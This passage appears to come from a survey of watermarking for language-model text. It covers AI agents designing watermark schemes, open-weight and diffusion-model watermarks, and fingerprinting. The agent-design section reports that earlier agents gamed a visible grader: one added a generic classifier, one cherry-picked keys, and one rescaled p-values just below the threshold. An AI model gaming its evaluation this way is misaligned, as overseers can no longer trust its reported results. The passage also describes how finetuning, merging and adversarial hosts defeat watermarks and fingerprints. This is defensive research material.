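The proof is simple, but the correction makes watermarks harder to detect. Gloaguen's team compared it with the smallest multiplier that let each scheme pass their statistical tests. On average, the full correction lowered the detection rate for paraphrased texts by 16.3 percentage points more than the smaller multiplier did. The smaller multiplier lowered the rate by at most 2.5 points compared with no correction, and was 1.08 or less for all but one of the agents' schemes described below. However,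 it has only passed tests on a sample of keys and texts and has no proof behind it.

For the stricter condition, that sample consists of 1,000 keys, each tested on 20,000 draws from a mix of chatbot replies and Wikipedia articles in ten languages. Without a correction, the tested configurations of the Gumbel-max watermark (AAR in the paper) and SynthID-Text failed, while TextSeal passed. The team used its own implementations, so the failures do not show that Google's or Anthropic's detector raises too many false alarms. The authors advise against using a watermark as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

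### Watermarks designed by AI agents

With these checks in place, Gloaguen's team could let AI agents design watermarks. Each agent worked in an isolated container with a graphics processor, internet access and code for existing schemes. When an agent submitted a scheme, a separate grader tested whether it was distortion-free and met both soundness conditions, then measured detection, robustness to four kinds of editing, and quality. The next agent started with all the earlier code and results. Normally the first agent could submit four schemes and each later agent only one. These limits led to more original ideas and less tuning of settings.

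The grader's data had to stay private because agents had exploited an earlier version in which they could see all of it. One agent added a classifier that recognised machine prose in general. Its detector was supposed to have a false positive rate of 1%, but it flagged 31% of unmarked chatbot replies. Another agent picked the key that scored best on the test texts. A third rescaled its p-values so that just few enough human test texts fell below the threshold, and described this in its submission.

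The final runs used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Astra at two effort settings. They produced 52 evaluated schemes for about $930 in API charges. Opus 5 cost $436, the two GPT-6 Astra runs $357 and $123, and Gemini 3.8 Flash $14, but Gemini only adjusted TextSeal's settings. Some agents added multipliers to their p-values. Without these multipliers, 23 of the 52 schemes would have failed the check for soundness given a key.

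ConcordMark, one of two schemes the team chose for a final comparison, is designed for robustness. It computes the context from groups of synonyms, so replacing a word with a synonym often leaves the context unchanged. The context usually starts with one token and grows when the same one keeps recurring in a reply. To keep replies varied, ConcordMark picks one of six keys at random for each reply and leaves up to the first 24 tokens unmarked. The detector tries all six keys and corrects for the extra chances of a match.

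RotationFirst is designed to preserve text quality, including variety among replies to the same prompt. The key and the context determine a direction in four-dimensional space for each group of synonyms, and the software draws another direction at random for each reply. A group's score depends on how closely its direction aligns with the reply's, so the same prompt leads to different scores each time. The detector isn't given the reply's direction, so it estimates it from the tokens it has already processed.

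The team used new prompts, new keys and a different paraphrasing model for the comparison. The table shows detection rates at a 1% threshold for English replies of 200 to 300 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, with the worst result from five keys. The last column shows how far Self-BLEU, which measures repetition between replies, moved from its value for the unmarked model.

| Scheme | Unedited | Half of words deleted | Half of words replaced by synonyms | Paraphrased | Change in Self-BLEU |
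|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 93% | 7% | 8% | 57% | 8.3% |
| SynthID-Text | 95% | 12% | 10% | 71% | 3.5% |
| TextSeal | 95% | 15% | 12% | 66% | 3.8% |
| ConcordMark, simple detector | 94% | 30% | 42% | 75% | 2.2% |
| ConcordMark, detector that runs a model | 96% | 34% | 48% | 82% | 2.2% |
| RotationFirst | 91% | 53% | 40% | 69% | 0.9% |

ConcordMark kept its advantage on a larger model, Qwen3.8 27B, where its stronger detector caught 83% of paraphrased English texts, compared with 70% for TextSeal and 57% for RotationFirst. RotationFirst again kept the most variety, but caught only 86% of unedited texts, compared with 97% for TextSeal. None of these figures includes the 1/β correction, so the stricter guarantee against false alarms does not apply to them.

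Gloaguen and colleagues did not evaluate the security of ConcordMark or RotationFirst, so it is unknown how easily a forger could learn either scheme. The schemes' short contexts are a concern because shorter contexts are easier to learn and leave fewer unfamiliar sequences to expose a forger. ConcordMark often uses a single token as context, and RotationFirst uses none the first time many words appear. However, the random key or direction in each reply makes the pattern harder to learn by simple counting. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that researchers now concentrate on automatic checks for security and other untested properties instead of designing more schemes.

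## Watermarks for open-weight and diffusion models

The watermarks described so far are added while the software draws each token, so they work only if the provider controls that software. Users of an open-weight model can download its parameters, or weights, and run it with their own software, drawing tokens from the original probabilities without the watermark. A watermark for such a model has to be built into the weights, so that the probabilities the model produces already favour green tokens.

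Users also change the weights, and the watermark may not survive this. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) call the ability to survive such changes durability and treat it as a separate requirement from robustness, which concerns edits to the text. They consider spoofing a smaller problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone with the weights can disable the safety training and have the model write harmful text with a genuine watermark, and so gains little from forging one.

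### Two ways to mark the weights

The first method is distillation, which a forger can also use to imitate a watermark. The provider keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and applies a Red-Green watermark to its probabilities. The provider then trains a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities, measuring the mismatch with KL divergence. The student has to learn which tokens are green after each context. With one-token contexts, that means one green list for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary.

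The second method adds random noise to the weights. In GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, the key determines a set of small random numbers ε, which the provider adds to part of the model. To check a text x, the detector computes the gradient of log p(x), which is the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the noisy model wrote the text, this direction tends to agree with the noise. The test statistic measures the agreement:

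Z = (ε · gradient) / (σ × length of the gradient)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For unmarked text, Z roughly follows a standard normal distribution. The detector has to run the model on every text it checks, which takes far more computation than counting green tokens.

An older scheme by Christ and colleagues, called Unremovable in the paper, adds noise only to a final layer that gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty. Prominent open models have no such layer, so a user can delete the one the scheme adds.

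### What ordinary changes do to the mark

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four changes that users commonly make to models for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. Merging averages the weights of two models, and finetuning trains a model further on new data. LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute, trains only a small set of added parameters.

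The team watermarked Llama 2 7B, made each change and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of texts the detector identified as watermarked at a 5% false positive rate.

| Change to the model | Distilled Red-Green | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half of weights pruned | 98–100% | 91–97% | not tested |
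| Equal merge with the original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| Full finetuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full finetuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Full finetuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Quantization and pruning do little harm to the watermark because they are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging the watermarked model equally with the original roughly halves the watermark's changes to the weights. Finetuning on general web text does the most damage because it trains the model on unmarked text of every kind. GaussMark held up somewhat better than distillation in these cases, but with only 100 texts per case, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

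Finetuning on maths seems to weaken the watermark less partly because the team tested the models on news articles. When they tested on maths instead, the watermark had weakened much more. Finetuning therefore erases the watermark fastest in the subject it covers.

The team also tried distilling the watermark with about 9 billion tokens, rather than the roughly 40 million in the usual recipe, using a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. After the model was finetuned on web text for 2,500 steps, the detector caught 63% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 47% for the usual recipe. After the same amount of finetuning on maths, it caught 81% instead of 48%.

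A model trained from scratch on the watermarked distribution did even better after maths finetuning, at 91%, but reached only 57% after finetuning on web text. The longer training therefore helps, but the detector still misses more than a third of texts after web finetuning. Training on this scale would be expensive for a large model, and nobody knows whether gains seen in a model as small as GPT-2 would carry over to a larger one.

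### Training against merges

Merging costs almost nothing, and users have shared more than 40,000 merged models on the site Hugging Face. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, prepare the watermark for this by simulating merges during distillation. At each training step, the software draws a random number α between 0.1 and 1 and forms a temporary mixture

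αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

where θ is the model in training and θ₀ the unmarked original. The software measures how far this mixture is from the watermarked teacher, then adjusts θ to reduce the gap. The model thus learns a watermark that remains detectable when the original dilutes it. Drawing a new α each time matters, because a version trained with α fixed at 0.3 did worse at every merge ratio, including 0.3 itself.

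In the main experiment, the team finetuned a watermarked Llama 3.1 8B once on maths and once on German, then merged the two resulting models with equal weight. With SLERP, a merging method that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, the new training raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 35% to 47% on English text, from 22% to 70% on German and from 8% to 53% on maths. The gain with SLERP averaged 25 percentage points, with a maximum of 51. The detector also caught more texts from the merged model than from either finetuned one, probably because each had lost the watermark mainly in its own subject.

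The problem also affects watermarks other than Red-Green. Merging the watermarked model in equal parts with the original cut detection of GaussMark from about 89% to 34%, and detection of a distilled Gumbel-max watermark to about 7%. Training the Gumbel-max watermark to withstand merging raised its detection after a merge to about 88%.

The new training does not protect against finetuning. After the German finetuning alone, the detector caught 34% of English texts from the model trained the new way and 35% from the one trained with ordinary distillation. Both methods also made the model's English less natural, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 3.8 to 5.4 with ordinary distillation and to 5.7 with the new method.

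### Recognising a model by its replies

A company that releases a model under a restrictive licence may suspect that another firm's chatbot runs on it. A fingerprint lets the company check by asking the chatbot questions. Most earlier fingerprints train the model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret prompt. Instructional Fingerprinting, for example, uses eight prompts made of random characters, all with the same reply. The firm running the chatbot can filter out such prompts, and finetuning can erase the reply.

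Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, instead train the model to watermark its replies in only one domain, such as French. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

The training loss has two parts. The first applies to French text and is the distillation loss described above, which pulls the model towards a watermarked copy of the original. The second applies to other text and adds up every rise in a token's probability above its original value. Since probabilities sum to one, any change raises the probability of at least one token, so the second part is zero only if the model's probabilities on that text have not changed.

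To check a chatbot, the owner sends 1,000 French prompts and joins the replies, each at most 200 tokens, into one text. After removing repeated combinations of context and token, the owner runs a single z-test with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The check costs about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

Pooling the replies makes even a badly damaged watermark detectable. Suppose finetuning has left 27% of tokens green, when chance would give 25%. One reply of 200 tokens then has z ≈ 0.65, which is practically no evidence. If the pooled replies contain 100,000 tokens after repeats are removed, the same 27% gives z ≈ 15.

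A fingerprint can therefore succeed where a watermark on every output fails, because the owner can query the suspected model for as much text as the test needs. It cannot identify the source of a single paragraph found online, because the finder has no way to get more text from that source, and ordinary English text would carry no mark anyway.

Limiting the watermark to French also made it more durable. The team took two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one watermarked only in French and the other in every domain, and finetuned them on general instructions or maths. Afterwards, the version watermarked only in French showed stronger evidence of the watermark in its French replies than the other did, which surprised the team. The result fits the earlier finding that finetuning erases a watermark fastest in the subject being trained on.

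The paper counts 25 ordinary scenarios, including different temperatures and system prompts, quantization, pruning, finetuning, and paraphrasing or translation of prompts and replies. Five more were designed to defeat this fingerprint:

- LoRA finetuning on French conversations
- full finetuning on the same conversations
- a paraphraser trained to remove Red-Green watermarks
- a system prompt that demands answers in English
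- an English opening inserted into every reply

The test found the fingerprint in all five runs of every scenario, on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The last two attacks made the models answer mostly in English, but French prompts still triggered a weak watermark. Neither of the two older fingerprints in the comparison survived when half the weights were pruned.

Hosts who know how a fingerprint works can evade it more effectively. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaded the domain-watermark scheme on 65% of queries, compared with 94% to 100% for nine other schemes. A host who learns that the domain is French can also block French prompts, but then loses French-speaking customers.

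The fingerprint had little effect on benchmarks. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and accuracy on the French benchmark fell by one to three points. The largest drop was on a coding test, from 37% to 31% for the smallest model. But the quality of French replies fell more than these scores suggest. When GPT-5 mini graded the replies out of ten, the average for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.9 to 4.8. A weaker watermark would do less harm, and 1,000 prompts were enough to detect even the weakest one the team tried, at least in an unaltered model.

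### When the context does not exist yet

Diffusion language models complicate watermarking even when the provider controls the sampling. The model starts with a row of blanks, called masks. At each step it computes a probability distribution for every position and fills in one or more blanks. It may choose the tenth token before the ninth, in which case the context that should determine the tenth token's green list doesn't exist yet.

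One workaround is to apply the watermark only where the context has already been generated, but this leaves many tokens unmarked. Another is to use a single green list for every context, but this is easy to forge and its false positive rate depends heavily on the key. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* tested this second approach with 100 keys on unmarked text at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The worst key flagged 17% of texts, compared with 1.7% for the worst key under the paper's own method.

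Their method uses the probabilities that the model has already computed for the blanks. Suppose the context is the previous token, and the software is about to fill in a word between two blanks. For the blank before the word, the model gives "was" a probability of 70% and "looked" 30%. For the blank after the word, it gives "and" 60% and "but" 40%.

The software calculates how likely each candidate is to be green. If "grey" is green after "was" and red after "looked", this probability is 0.7. It also calculates how likely the candidate is to make the next token green. If "and" is green after "grey" and "but" is red, this probability is 0.6. The software adds δ times the sum of the two probabilities to the candidate's logit. With δ = 4, "grey" gains 5.2. If the probabilities for "overcast" are 0.3 and 0.4, it gains 2.8. The difference of 2.4 multiplies the odds of "grey" against "overcast"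 by about 11.

In general, the new probability of a token u is proportional to

p(u) × exp(δ[a(u) + b(u)])

where a(u) is the chance that u is green and b(u) the chance that u makes the next token green. Once the previous token is in place, a(u) is either 0 or 1, and this part becomes the ordinary Red-Green boost. The detector does not change at all, since it sees only finished text, in which every token has its context.

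The rule comes from the same kind of optimisation problem as the Red-Green scheme, with a limit on KL divergence. Here the exact solution depends on itself, because changing one position changes the contexts of others. Recomputing the result several times works only slightly better than a single round.

The table compares the method with the first workaround on two open diffusion models, at a 1% false positive rate. The texts averaged 275 tokens for LLaDA-8B and 213 for Dream-7B.

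| Model | Watermark | Detected | GPT-4o's rating out of 10 | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None | – | 8.95 | 59.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Only where context exists | 63% | 8.48 | 55.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | New method | 99% | 8.43 | 56.0% |
| Dream-7B | None | – | 8.45 | 50.4% |
| Dream-7B | Only where context exists | 49% | 7.95 | 35.8% |
| Dream-7B | New method | 99% | 7.76 | 50.1% |

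On LLaDA-8B, the new method detected texts of about 50 tokens as reliably as the workaround detected texts of 350. Some losses in quality were larger than average. LLaDA's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65% to 55%.

The watermark stayed easy to detect in texts of about 300 tokens until random deletions or substitutions affected more than about 30% of the words. Replacements that fit the sentence weakened it less, because the method also partly marks the likely alternatives to each word. Paraphrasing and translation into Chinese and back weakened it considerably, but longer texts partly offset this.

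The method added about 9 milliseconds per token before the team optimised the code, and very little afterwards. The watermark is applied during sampling, so anyone who downloads LLaDA or Dream can run the model without it. The team also adapted GaussMark to LLaDA, which puts the watermark in the model's weights, but this watermark was harder to detect at the same text quality.
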